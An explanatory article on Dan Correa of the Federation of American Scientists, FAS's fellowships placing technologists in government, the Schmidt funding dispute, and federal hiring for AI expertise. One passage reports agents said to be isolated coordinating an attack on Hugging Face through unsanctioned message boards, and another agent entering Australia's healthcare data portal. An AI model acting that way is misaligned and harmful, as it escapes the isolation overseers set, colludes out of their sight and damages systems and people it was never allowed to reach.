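# Dan Correa on government capacity and technical talent for governing AI

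## Who is Dan Correa, and what does he say government lacks?

Dan (Daniel) Correa is the chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonpartisan US nonprofit that works on science and technology policy. He trained in law and economics, and has spent much of his career on how people with scientific and technical knowledge get involved in government decisions. He thinks the United States is facing a technological revolution, including AI, with public institutions from the last century, and will have to rebuild them with scientists and technologists working inside them. He has made this case in interviews, essays and letters since 2021, mostly about research funding and only occasionally about AI.

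### FAS and Correa's route to it

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945. Correa said in a March 2022 interview, Luminary Labs' *Science, infrastructure, and American innovation*, that they thought the policy questions of the nuclear age were too important for scientists to watch from the sidelines. In the letter that opens FAS's 2025 annual report, he writes that the federation pressed in its early years for measures against nuclear risk and for an independent National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that now funds basic research across most fields outside medicine. In FAS's *Revitalizing and Leading FAS*, the chief executive who took over in 1970 recalls an organisation with 1,000 members and an annual budget of $7,000 that was "very near death".

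Correa entered government through a fellowship with FUSE, a programme that brings outside professionals into public service. In 2014–15, FUSE placed him in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, and he became its assistant director for innovation policy. He told FUSE in December 2021 that the fellowship had set the course of everything he did afterwards, and that too few technically skilled people understand how they could serve. He is recommending a route that worked for him, which is relevant when weighing his views on staffing.

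According to his Federation of American Scientists (FAS) biography, Correa set up the Federal Innovation Council, a forum for senior officials, in 2017 at the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit concerned with the federal workforce. He also led a project at Stanford University that asked technical and policy experts to write proposals officials could act on. In 2019 he joined FAS to do this on a larger scale with the Day One Project. He became acting president in January 2021, when his predecessor left for the Biden administration, and the board then made him chief executive (*FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer*).

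The Day One Project began as a plan to give the winner of the 2020 election 100 science and technology proposals, ready for the first day in office. Correa told Luminary Labs that it rested on three hypotheses. The first was that ideas get further when their backers design them for a particular political opportunity. The second was that good ideas often come from unexpected people, so the project should collect them from outside instead of generating its own. The third was that a proposal has to explain how an official would carry it out, whether by legislation, regulation, procurement or some other tool. FAS calls this approach "policy entrepreneurship", which means developing a specific idea and then pushing until someone adopts it. Correa sees the customers for these ideas as staff members who are unknown to the public.

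In a March 2024 post for the Federation of American Scientists, "Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas", he counted 18 training rounds, 183 participants and 132 memos beyond the first batch. He also pointed to the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which one early memo had proposed and had since received more than $2.5 billion. This is his own list of successes, and the memo may not have caused the agency's creation. The experience still shaped his argument. Even a memo that specifies every step needs someone competent to carry it out, and in the 2022 interview he concluded that "implementation is fundamentally about people".

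### Capacity, talent and two different jobs

Government capacity means the staff, skills, legal powers, money and working methods that let a government carry out what it decides. Correa's 2024 post describes it more loosely as the "ability to deliver, spanning talent, spending, culture, and more". Technical talent is a narrower term for people with working expertise in fields such as machine learning, software, security or data, as distinct from general policy staff. An agency could hire ten excellent machine-learning engineers and still lack capacity if it had no power to demand documents from an AI company or no computers to test a model on.

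AI also gives government two jobs that need expertise, and discussions of staffing tend to treat them as one. One is governing AI that others make, by deciding what developers must test and disclose, checking their claims, and responding when a system causes harm. The other is using AI in public services, which means choosing, buying or building systems and then supervising them. The Partnership for Public Service combined both when it asked for federal leaders to become "smart users and regulators of AI".

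Overseeing AI and using it within government are overlapping jobs, but they need different people. Oversight needs specialists who can examine an advanced model and read its developer's safety evidence sceptically. Such people are scarce in government. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. An agency that wants to use AI well has a greater need for engineers, designers and buyers who understand its programmes. Public trust affects both jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Who Governs Government AI?* cites an October 2025 Pew Research Center study in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The paper treats trust as a condition for adopting the technology at all.

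Correa moves from discussing government's use of technology to discussing the governance of AI without marking the change. When President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Correa welcomed it in the Federation of American Scientists' *‘Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI’ is Necessary and Urgent* (2023), saying that AI demanded public attention "especially when applied to government services". In 2024 he singled out a favourite memo on government capacity, which concerns the "Authority to Operate", the security approval that federal software needs before an agency can run it. Both examples are about government as a user of technology, but by 2026 he was writing about the governance of AI.

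### The argument

In 2022 Correa told Luminary Labs that technical expertise was still "more the exception than the norm" in too many areas of policy. His example was the Department of Education, which he said had a tiny budget for transformative research and few tools for it, even though new insights and tools might help schools a great deal. He acknowledged that the government already had many talented people, but he wanted more "public-sector entrepreneurs", officials who can use unfamiliar methods such as incentive prizes or new forms of procurement. He also wanted existing staff to get more help learning to use these methods.

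In *Science and Technology Must Deliver for the Public*, a Federation of American Scientists essay from June 2026, Correa and Christofer Nelson, who heads the Association of Science and Technology Centers, also argue that the American research system "was largely built for last century's world". As evidence, they say the NSF and the Department of Energy are more than 70 years old. (The NSF dates from 1950, but the Department of Energy took its present form only in 1977.) They say compliance rules have multiplied without evidence that most of them improve results, and that researchers with federal grants now often spend more time on compliance than on their work, though they give no figures. The essay mentions AI governance once, listing it first among the challenges that it says demand a more responsive system, along with biotechnology, energy security and community health.

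Old age does not by itself show that an institution is failing, and people who agree that the research agencies are outdated disagree about what to do with them. The first goal of *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published three weeks after the essay, is to put the individual scientist ahead of "legacy institutions". Correa and Nelson try to prevent a destructive reading of their own case by distinguishing reform that strengthens the system from change that weakens its capacity. They place in the second group a rule that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, was then proposing and that research institutions had criticised as a threat to their work. The distinction is sensible, but they give no test for telling the two apart in advance.

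Correa's annual report letter, from December 2025, gives the same diagnosis more gently. After a year of upheaval in federal funding, he writes that society's relationship with science is "due for a renewal" and that nobody can take an exact blueprint for it from the past. He mentions AI for its effects on biological risks and nuclear weapons, two subjects FAS worked on that year.

In May 2026 FAS finished an 18-month project on AI and global risk with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. In the announcement by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), Correa said that technical advances in AI "are already outpacing our expectations", and he saw a need to bring experts from several disciplines together. Three years earlier, welcoming the Biden order, he had said that FAS did not regard AI as the kind of existential threat that atomic energy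 had been. The two remarks are compatible, since the later one concerns speed rather than severity, but the tone has changed. The call in May to start "building government capacity" came from his colleague Jedidah Isler, FAS's chief science officer. Other FAS staff usually supply most of the AI-specific detail.

Correa's fullest statement came in August, in *Experimenting with Science and Structure in Government* (Correa, 2026), the first of a planned series of conversations. He talks with Seemay Chou, a biochemist who co-founded the research company Arcadia Science, and Loren DeJonge Schulman, FAS's director of government capacity. He says that a technological revolution that will upend many things also "does provide a window" to change "archaic institutions that are calcified", though it is tempting to conclude that nobody ever could. He also sees a nearer opportunity in 2027, when the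 NSF is due for reauthorization and Congress can rewrite the law that governs it.

This is the first Day One hypothesis again, on a much larger scale. An opening makes change possible but doesn't determine its direction, so Correa says reformers must deliberately build the ability to experiment into the institutions. Correa (2026) made the same point a month earlier in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, which rejects the idea that turmoil in research funding makes it the wrong time to try new models. Timing may still be a problem, since DeJonge Schulman warned in the August conversation that Congress often delays reauthorizations, sometimes for a very long time.

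### Three kinds of experimentation

"Experimental" has a fairly strict meaning in this conversation. For Chou, an experiment must be able to fail, because people who hedge every attempt never learn whether a new approach works. Correa then sorts the possibilities for government into three groups.

In the most cautious arrangement, a foundation or private laboratory takes the risk of testing an idea, and if it works, the government adopts it at a scale nobody else can provide. Correa's main example is the focused research organisation, a team that works for a limited time on one scientific problem. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the model in a Day One memo in 2020, and philanthropists paid for the early teams. The NSF has since followed with a programme called X-Labs, at roughly two per cent of its research budget. In an older case, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private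 funder, backed people instead of projects, and the National Institutes of Health later added grants of that type. Correa concedes that one can "quibble" over whether government has taken up either model on the right scale.

A bolder arrangement gives part of government the explicit job of experimenting. He cites a metascience unit at the NSF. Metascience is the study of how research itself works, including which ways of funding it produce the most. He describes its forerunner as the Evidence Act, which gave agencies a mandate to ask questions about their work and use the answers. He argues for this because "we actually don't know enough" about how to fund and organise breakthrough science. In *To speed scientific progress, understand how science policy works*, Clancy, Correa and colleagues had earlier called for closer partnerships between researchers and policymakers, because academic findings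 seldom change how anyone runs science. The Institute for Progress, a think tank on whose board he sits, also lists a 2022 proposal of his to award some NSF grants by lottery and evaluate the results.

Correa's remaining proposal is to give talented people the freedom to shape a whole field. They would look for the bottlenecks that hold it back and direct the government's effort at them. He adds that nobody even needs to call this experimental. It is the vaguest of his proposals, and the one that bears most on staffing. He says that research agencies are not organised this way and that it would take a very different structure, "talent model, and level of empowerment". He gives no example, but a natural one would be the programme managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, who have wide discretion over money for a limited term. In 2022 Correa praised DARPA and said of new agencies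 modelled on it that "people have to staff those for them to be real".

He would also like the NSF to have more outside help. Unlock Aid, a nonprofit, used to give the US Agency for International Development ideas and hold it to account for results. He notes that the NSF has no similar group, and no charitable foundation like the one allied with the Department of Energy.

### From research funding to AI oversight

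Nearly all of these examples come from research agencies, mostly the NSF. He is often interviewed in the context of research, too. In October 2025, for example, he was a guest on *Accelerate Science Now*, a podcast by a coalition that SeedAI organised to speed up science (*Accelerate Science Now*, 2025). The examples may be hard to apply to AI oversight because the NSF gives money to people who want it, whereas an AI overseer has to get information, and sometimes compliance, from companies that may not want to give either.

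Adopting what others have tested works only in part for AI. Outside groups can develop ways of examining AI models, and a government can adopt the ones that work. But an AI company that designs the tests for its own products has far more to gain from a flattering result than a foundation trying out a new type of grant. If most of the expertise is in those companies, as the Center for a New American Security found, the government needs some independent expertise just to judge what it is adopting. Adoption is also slow compared with AI development. Focused research organisations took about five years to get from a memo to an NSF programme, while AI developers replace their leading models within months.

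Experimental units fit better. The same think tank names three capacities that managing AI risk requires: situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. A unit that tried out rules on a small scale and revised them would help with agility, and it might improve the government's knowledge of what AI systems can do. It would do much less for incident response, which depends on trained people and clear powers being in place before anything happens. Chou's criterion is also harder to accept here, because a failed safety rule may harm people who never agreed to the trial, whereas a failed grant scheme wastes some of the funder's money. Even in science, Chou would not have government go first, because it is responsible for lasting infrastructure.

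Empowered individuals need expertise to govern AI too, but giving them discretion is harder to justify. A research manager may act on a hunch, while an official who orders a company to delay a product has to show legal grounds and treat its competitors alike. Even a talented official can do little in that post without a statute that authorizes such orders.

Correa's argument assumes, without stating it, that a shortage of skilled people holds AI oversight back more than a shortage of legal power or political will. The America First Policy Institute, on the political right, shares much of his diagnosis but puts it more broadly. Its brief *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* complains that Washington lacked "the staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to foresee where AI was going. Correa says a good deal about staff and skill but very little about mandate. He also doesn't say which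 agency should oversee AI, how many specialists it would need, or why political leaders would listen to them.

Correa's broadest policy programme does not connect government capacity with AI. *Agenda for an American Renewal* (Jaro and Correa, 2025) proposes new federal spending on research, industry, childcare, education, housing and health, which would reach $150–175 billion a year on its high estimate. Its discussion of AI cites DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, as a sign that the United States can no longer take its lead for granted. "State capacity" appears once, among the reasons why services such as childcare and housing are scarce and expensive. The paper proposes admitting more highly educated immigrants for technical work, but its table of costs has no line for hiring technologists into government. The 2024 post lists government capacity and AI as priorities under separate headings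 and does not connect them either.

The lack of detail is understandable, since these are short pieces for general readers and a chief executive can reasonably leave the details of AI policy to specialists on the staff. Still, anyone who wants to apply Correa's argument to AI has to supply the missing steps. He is more specific about how to bring people into government. In 2021 he described FAS's Talent Hub to FUSE as a broker that works out where in government a specialist could make a large difference, finds a candidate, and helps that person through the federal hiring system.

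## How does FAS put technologists into government?

Since March 2021, FAS has used its Talent Hub to lend specialists, whom it calls Impact Fellows, to public bodies for fixed terms. An agency can get an engineer or a data scientist without creating a permanent job, and often without paying the salary. In those cases, someone outside government pays a person who works inside it, which critics have objected to since the programme's first year.

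### From request to placement

When an agency lacks a particular skill, its staff send the Federation of American Scientists' Talent Hub a description of the post, according to the FAS paper *People are Policy*. FAS considers the post for full or partial funding, then advertises for candidates. The fellow works alongside career staff for the advertised term, and the agency decides how much of the work must be done in the office. The Talent Hub also advises agencies that want to use flexible hiring powers themselves.

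The usual legal route is an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law that lets a university, nonprofit or other government lend staff to a federal agency. According to COSSA's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a briefing for social scientists, the sponsoring organisation pays the salary, and companies may not be sponsors. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, says in its guidance that these loans should serve "a sound public purpose". In a letter to the White House science office, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2023) noted that the agency must also draw up an agreement covering goals, pay, supervision and the applicable conflict-of-interest laws.

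An IPA assignment can give an outsider unusual access. Dayanand Manoli of Georgetown University, who was not an FAS fellow, described his assignment at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, in the National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024). He worked as if he were an employee and could handle confidential data. The same access would matter in AI oversight, because experts cannot check what a developer has given the government unless they can see it. Manoli added that a borrowed worker still takes up the agency's time, because someone has to create the position and train the newcomer.

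The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) tells applicants that most Impact Fellows are its contractors and a few are its employees. It pays them from a pool of grants from more than 20 philanthropic donors. Some of the money is public. In its tax filing for the year to June 2023, which Impala's *Federation of American Scientists* reproduces, FAS reported the largest federal grant in its history, from the Department of Agriculture, to run a food systems fellowship. The filing lists the whole fellowship programme at $10.5 million.

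### How many fellows, and how many on AI

FAS placed 10 fellows in 2021, according to that year's annual report. Jordan Dworkin of FAS told the National Academies workshop that FAS placed 43 fellows across 11 federal agencies in 2022. The tax filing gives the number as 50 by mid-2023. By 2025, more than 100 had worked in the federal government, according to *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*, a pair of FAS profiles of former fellows. These figures can't be added together because some cover a single year and others may be running totals.

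The Washington Times (2022), citing Politico, reported that the fellows had worked in the departments of Energy, Education, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Homeland Security, as well as the Federal Trade Commission and two White House councils. At least six were in the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which consults for other agencies.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) does not appear to have published a count of fellows who worked on AI, and the known cases are few. Its first fellow, John Whitmer, went to the research arm of the Department of Education. In one project there, before the release of ChatGPT, he assessed whether AI could score the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test that tracks what American pupils know. Another fellow worked on immigration policy and AI at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. FAS also advertised a one-year post at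 the Department of Energy, *Critical and Emerging Technologies Impact Fellow*, that covered AI among other technologies.

As FAS described them, these jobs involved the government's own use of AI or policy in areas that AI affects. None involved examining an AI company's models or enforcing rules against the company. The Talent Hub may have made other placements closer to oversight, but judging by the public record, it has little experience supplying the specialists governments find hardest to get.

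### An AI director for a state government

In the most detailed AI example, FAS sought an engineer in 2025 to spend 24 months in a state's Department of Information Technology, with applications due by 31 October. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow* lists a salary of $164,000 a year and a requested five to seven years' experience leading engineering teams. FAS named neither the state nor the official to whom the director would report. It listed the post as a full-time job on its own staff, so FAS would employ the director while they worked for the state.

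The director would look for places where experiments with AI could help most, and find out what was slowing agencies down. FAS suggested the obstacles might be a lack of expertise, slow procedures or unsuitable infrastructure. The director would then develop ways to remove them, build and test prototypes, and make the good ones reliable enough for daily use. Possible early projects included speeding up permitting and replacing old computer systems.

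A later version, also titled *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow*, was more specific about the job. The director would design an AI Innovation Lab that the state was now building to serve its agencies. The director would also hold office hours for agencies, help shape a programme that takes beginners from a first idea to a working system, and sometimes write software with them. The state also wanted a strategy for MLOps, the routine work of deploying, monitoring and updating machine-learning systems. Pilot projects often fail at this stage, because a prototype needs someone to maintain it.

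In return, the state hoped for better public services, more efficient operations and greater trust in government. It also wanted to know which AI tools to build and which to buy, and to become a national model. These hopes come from a job advertisement, and FAS has published no results showing whether they were met. FAS later advertised the post again, this time as contract work, in *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow (Contract)*. The job may have been hard to fill, though FAS gave no reason for advertising it again.

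This job builds capacity in Correa's sense, since the director has to change how agencies work as well as supply a missing skill. But it would add almost nothing to the state's ability to regulate AI developers. FAS has also recruited for a state labor department and, in 2026, for a member of Congress's office, where a fellow with a technical background could work more on AI legislation.

### Fellows who write policy

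FAS also runs the AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, which deals directly with the dangers of advanced AI but does not put anyone in a government job. It offers part-time training to people who have a policy idea and want officials to adopt it. FAS ran an earlier round from January to June 2025 with the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that convenes policy discussions. The current round runs from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027.

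The Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* takes about five hours a week, roughly 100 hours in all, and pays a $5,000 stipend. Each fellow publishes a memo on one problem in the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, with a plan for persuading the people who would have to carry it out. FAS provides a mentor, training and introductions, and the fellows present their memos in Washington at the end. FAS particularly wants early- to mid-career people with little direct policy experience, continuing the Day One Project's approach of backing outsiders.

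About 3,700 people applied for the 2026 group. In October, Clara Langevin announced the fellows in the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). Their projects include better evaluation of frontier models before government uses them, stronger protections against biological threats, and training the workforce that AI safety needs.

Langevin argues that the fellowship is needed because a debate that used to be hypothetical is now about real events. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and limited its release. Researchers at Stanford used AI to help design viruses that kill bacteria, which Langevin describes as a scientific advance that also raises biosecurity questions. Her most serious example is an attack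 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. She writes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were supposed to be isolated from one another but coordinated the attack through unsanctioned message boards. She adds that another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system.

She then describes the proposals that followed. Members of both parties in Congress backed a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems, and leading scientists called for a new international body. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, roughly the reverse of the Talent Hub. Langevin thinks that no single measure is enough and that governments also need ways to test models, updated laws and the capacity to respond when something goes wrong. She wants the fellows to work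 out the details.

The incidents are good evidence that governments need to prepare, but weaker evidence for the fellowship as a remedy. The fellows' memos will not appear until February 2027, and someone in government will then need to adopt them. The fellowship can help if governments lack workable proposals, but it can do little about a lack of officials to carry them out, except where a fellow's proposal is about staffing.

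The 3,700 applicants are evidence that some technical people are interested in public policy. But they applied to work five hours a week alongside another job, not to leave that job for two years, so we can't tell from their number how many would take a government post.

### Donors and the White House science office

The main objection to the Impact Fellowship is that donors who pay for government staff may gain influence over policy. This became a public dispute on 28 March 2022, when Politico reported on links between the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with investments in several AI companies. His philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at OSTP, according to Ben Winters's summary in *Playing Both Sides* (2022), written for the Electronic Privacy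 Information Center, a civil liberties group. Winters added that other staff had similar arrangements, and that OSTP's lawyers had urged one person to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, later filed a whistleblower complaint, according to *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a group critical of large technology companies.

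Schmidt Futures could not sponsor an IPA assignment because it was a limited liability company, but it could give money to FAS, a nonprofit that could. Grassley's letter describes what Politico found about Aidinoff. In an internal email of August 2021, an OSTP official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him and that he would join as an FAS fellow. He held the fellowship for six weeks, until he became OSTP's acting chief of staff.

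In December 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials through FAS. The Washington Times placed all of these jobs in the White House, but the departments it listed fit better with Grassley's description of posts across the Biden administration. In January 2023 Grassley wrote to ten federal bodies to ask for their agreements with the fellows and their correspondence with FAS. He was concerned that Schmidt had invested in companies such as Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military, while the fellows worked on science and technology for the government. He did not identify any decision that a fellow had made in Schmidt's favour.

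Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), published on the day of the first article, called the claim of undue influence unsubstantiated. Schmidt Futures said it was one of 20 contributors to the Talent Hub, that a neutral party distributed the money according to need, and that it had no control over appointments or policies. It also said that OSTP had used pooled philanthropic money for more than 25 years and made its own hiring decisions. In December a White House spokesperson also denied that Schmidt was influencing policy and pointed to the administration's ethics rules. Schmidt's spokesperson said he had met every disclosure requirement. None of these accounts includes a reply from FAS.

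The funder's defence does not establish how much each of the 20 contributors gave, and the Tech Transparency Project notes that Schmidt Futures, as a for-profit company, did not have to disclose its grants. The email about Aidinoff also fits poorly with the idea of a neutral pool, because it matches one donor with one person. But it describes a department looking for money and does not show that Schmidt chose him.

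The Tech Transparency Project goes further and calls the fellows part of an "influence apparatus". Some of its evidence deserves attention. One fellow at the General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for other agencies, worked for Schmidt Futures at the same time, and his name disappeared from the FAS website around the time of the first Politico article. Much of the rest relies on overlap between the fellows' subjects and Schmidt's investments. For example, the group counts six fellows who worked on clean energy, because Schmidt had invested in energy start-ups. An investor in so many industries would overlap with almost any group of technologists.

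The public evidence shows a conflict of interest that needed managing, but not that a donor changed a policy. Influence can be hard to see, though. If agencies want more fellows than FAS can afford, whoever decides which posts to fund also helps to decide which problems get expert attention. The risk is greater in AI oversight, where a large share of the wealthy people interested in the subject have investments in the industry. FAS still has a personal link to Schmidt's former organisation through Kumar Garg, once a senior director there, who joined FAS's board in March 2026 (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

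Winters argued that Congress should pay for the government's own work on AI accountability, so it would not have to rely on outside groups with conflicts of interest. This position is consistent with Correa's view that government lacks capacity, but differs on who should pay to build it. The Agriculture Department's grant shows that FAS can run a fellowship on public money. When FAS advertised for the state AI director, who would advise on what technology to buy, it did not say where the salary would come from. Naming the funder of every post would be an easy improvement.

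### What stays when a fellow leaves

The other problem with this model is that fellows take their knowledge with them when they leave, and public money would not solve that. Dworkin told the National Academies workshop that FAS intends each placement to give an office a short-term boost and to persuade it to invest in the same skills for longer. He suggested that a number of host offices had gone on to hire longer-term experts in the same roles. That is the best available answer to the problem, but it comes from FAS, and he gave no figures.

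Fellows have followed different career paths. Aidinoff stayed on in government, at least for a time. Whitmer founded a firm that helps education companies and foundations build and evaluate AI systems, so some of what he learned about government now helps its suppliers. Keana Kaleikini, who advised the Department of Health and Human Services until May 2025, is studying for a doctorate in public health. FAS does not appear to have published how many fellows take permanent government jobs.

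A temporary expert can have a lasting effect. At the tax agency, Manoli and his colleagues sent simplified notices to a random group of people who could claim a tax credit, and more of them responded than in the group that got the usual notice. The agency adopted the new design nationally before the researchers had published their paper. Manoli doubted that the work would have been possible without the agency's existing habit of using research. A fellow who joins an office without that habit may have much less lasting effect.

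AI makes this harder because a redesigned notice works for years with little attention, while an AI system needs monitoring and methods for testing models soon go out of date. The state that wanted an AI director seems to have recognized this, since it asked for practices that would keep AI in use over the longer term. It would still need permanent staff to follow them after 24 months. One advantage of short terms is that each new fellow can bring more recent knowledge of the technology.

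There appears to be no independent evaluation of the Impact Fellowship. In its job listing *Director, Fellowships and Products*, FAS sought someone to merge the Talent Hub with the Day One Project and to track how placements affect government capacity and policy. The figures FAS has released so far only count placements, so they don't show whether an agency would have managed the same work without a fellow.

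## Why does the US government struggle to hire AI specialists, and what would FAS change?

A fellow can fill a gap for a year or two, but an agency that wants lasting AI expertise has to recruit through the ordinary civil service. FAS staff argue that federal hiring turns away capable people who are willing to serve, and they blame slow, badly designed procedures more than low pay. The Biden and second Trump administrations have both tried methods that FAS recommends, with mixed results.

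### One vacancy, from description to start date

An agency that wants to hire a machine-learning specialist to test AI systems starts with a position description, which sets out the job's duties and grade. If the work has changed a lot since the last description, personnel specialists have to reclassify the job. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Improving Government Capacity*, Peter Bonner, a former associate director of OPM who became a senior fellow at FAS, calls such steps "black boxes" because the hiring manager can't see what happens inside them.

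Specialists may then not recognise the job from its advertisement. In *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* (2025), published by rebuilding.tech and the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Sophia Brown-Heidenreich and Remco Zwetsloot give the example of a technical AI policy job titled "IT Specialist". *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, reports that some recent advertisements for jobs meant to speed up the use of AI did not mention AI or technology. Agencies usually post the vacancy on USAJobs, the federal jobs website, and wait for specialists to find it.

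Applicants have traditionally rated their own skills, and anyone who chose "expert" for every skill could advance without being checked. Human resources staff then compared résumés with the job description, which favoured people who copied its wording. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, written in spring 2026 by a former White House budget official, describes a nationally recognised programmer whom the Department of Defense initially rejected. The programmer's résumé showed real expertise but lacked the Office of Personnel Management's keywords.

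In May 2025, Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot reported that HR professionals with no background in the job's subject evaluated applicants for 90% of open positions. They applied veterans' preference, which gives former members of the armed forces an advantage in federal hiring, and sent the manager only the top three résumés. A manager who liked none of them had to start again. According to the rebuilding.tech paper, only 51% of USAJobs postings led to a hire, though that figure covers every kind of federal job and the paper does not give the year of the data.

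According to the same paper, federal agencies take six to nine months to fill a critical technical post, while technology companies take weeks. In May 2025, OPM set a government-wide hiring target of 80 days. After an offer, the specialist may still have to wait for a background check, and Bonner warned that agencies risk losing people at this stage. By the time the specialist starts, the developer may have replaced the AI system the agency wanted to test.

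Pay is also a problem. Brookings identified the pay grade of nearly 35,000 technical job listings, and 60% were GS-12 or higher on the main federal scale. GS-12 pay starts at around $100,000, and the top grade, GS-15, stops just under $190,000. The Executive Office of the President conceded in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) that the government could not match private pay for technical roles. The gap is probably widest for people who can examine the most advanced models, because the companies that build those models want to hire the same few people.

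Federal technologists told Brookings that a lack of promotions was a bigger problem than pay. Many can advance only by leaving government. Job security used to partly make up for this, and 77% of Americans in a survey that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites thought it was a key reason for choosing federal work. Participants at an FAS workshop described in the federation's *Trust Me* feared that without this stability, nobody would accept what the government pays.

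### How FAS would fill the post

FAS wants people who know the work to judge the applicants. In a Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessment (SME-QA), practising specialists would read every résumé for the machine-learning job. Applicants who passed would then have to prove their claimed expertise in a structured interview, a coding exercise or a written test. Other practitioners would run this stage, while HR staff made sure the process followed the rules.

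The departments of Health and Human Services and the Interior piloted this method. According to the rebuilding.tech paper, the share of qualified applicants reaching hiring managers rose from zero to 52%, although the experts found fewer qualified candidates in total. At Interior, the average time to select someone fell from 45 days to 16.

These are large improvements, but the paper compares results before and after the change, without a control group or a count of the vacancies. A starting point of zero suggests that the agencies chose jobs they had been struggling to fill, and any new method might have improved those results. The 29 days saved are also a small part of a process that takes six to nine months, so a specialist would still wait at least five months. The pilots are better evidence that experts choose well than that using them solves the delay.

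Expert assessment also takes a lot of experts' time, and an agency with no AI specialists has nobody to do it. Pooled hiring would let agencies share the work. OPM or a lead agency would advertise the job once on behalf of several agencies, test the applicants once, and put those who passed on a shared list, or "certificate", that any of the agencies could hire from. The Biden administration's most ambitious use of pooled hiring was for its infrastructure programme, when OPM worked with seven agencies and hired roughly 5,000 people. The Department of Agriculture hired 39 HR specialists from a single list.

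The former budget official admits that this often went wrong. Agencies did not trust tests that others had run, so they screened the candidates again. Some asked for candidates and then hired slowly, or not at all. Many managers never heard that a list existed, and those who did might need permission to open it. Agencies could not easily use a list for Washington jobs to fill posts elsewhere. When agencies complained, the official and colleagues at the centre "treated compliance problems as communication problems" and sent more guidance.

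In the version FAS now proposes, agencies would commit funded posts before anyone advertised, and their own experts would help design the tests. Hiring software would alert managers about to advertise for a data scientist if a suitable list of candidates already existed. Agencies would interview on the same days and be able to make offers within 48 hours, so a candidate who applied once could hear from several of them at about the same time. This should work well for data scientists, whom many agencies need. It would help less with people who can test the most advanced AI models, because few agencies have such jobs to pool.

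Better tests help little if the right people don't apply. In *Breaking Down the New Memos on Federal Hiring*, FAS and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, criticise agencies for relying on USAJobs and praise active recruiting. Bonner pointed to the Army Corps of Engineers and the Department of Energy, which use recruiting software to attract candidates. FAS has also proposed regional hiring drives. Its *Unpacking Hiring* gives an example target of 750 new federal employees in the Columbus area in a year, including 45 data scientists.

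Agencies can also use legal shortcuts. The most important is direct-hire authority, which lets them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources For Federal Managers* covers others, including fellowship appointments and IPA loans. Agencies have long neglected these powers. In *Technical Talent Strategies to Build Capacity, Accelerate Priorities, and Drive Change* (2021), the Day One Project urged them to use the "underutilized hiring mechanisms" they already had. Direct hire would bring in the machine-learning specialist sooner, but someone would still have to check that the person could do the job.

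### The AI talent surge and the 2025 cuts

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 started an AI talent surge that tried several of these methods at once. Its purposes included regulating AI and using it in government. The following month, applications for AI jobs in the government's technology fellowships and similar programmes rose by an average of 288%. At one career fair, 32 agencies promoted about 100 roles to 4,500 potential applicants and made more than 100 hires. About 30% of AI job announcements used direct-hire authority.

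Agencies had hired more than 150 people by the end of March 2024, according to the Executive Office of the President. They planned to hire over 500 more by the end of fiscal year 2025 and said they would need 350 beyond that. These numbers include "AI-enabling" staff such as lawyers, product managers and recruiters, so they don't show how many recruits could examine an AI model. Still, the response suggests that a shortage of interested people was not the main obstacle.

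The surge also exposed a shortage of technical resources that recruitment could not fix. In a survey of 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, about half said they lacked access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, so specialists newly hired into their offices might have lacked it too.

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, and hundreds of thousands of people left. They included AI experts from the surge, according to Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent* (2025), which cites TIME magazine. According to Brookings, these experts were vulnerable because many had been in their jobs for less than a year, and agencies can dismiss new federal employees more easily during a probationary period of up to three years. The government also lost technologists from the US Digital Service,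 a White House team, and from 18F, a technology unit that no longer exists.

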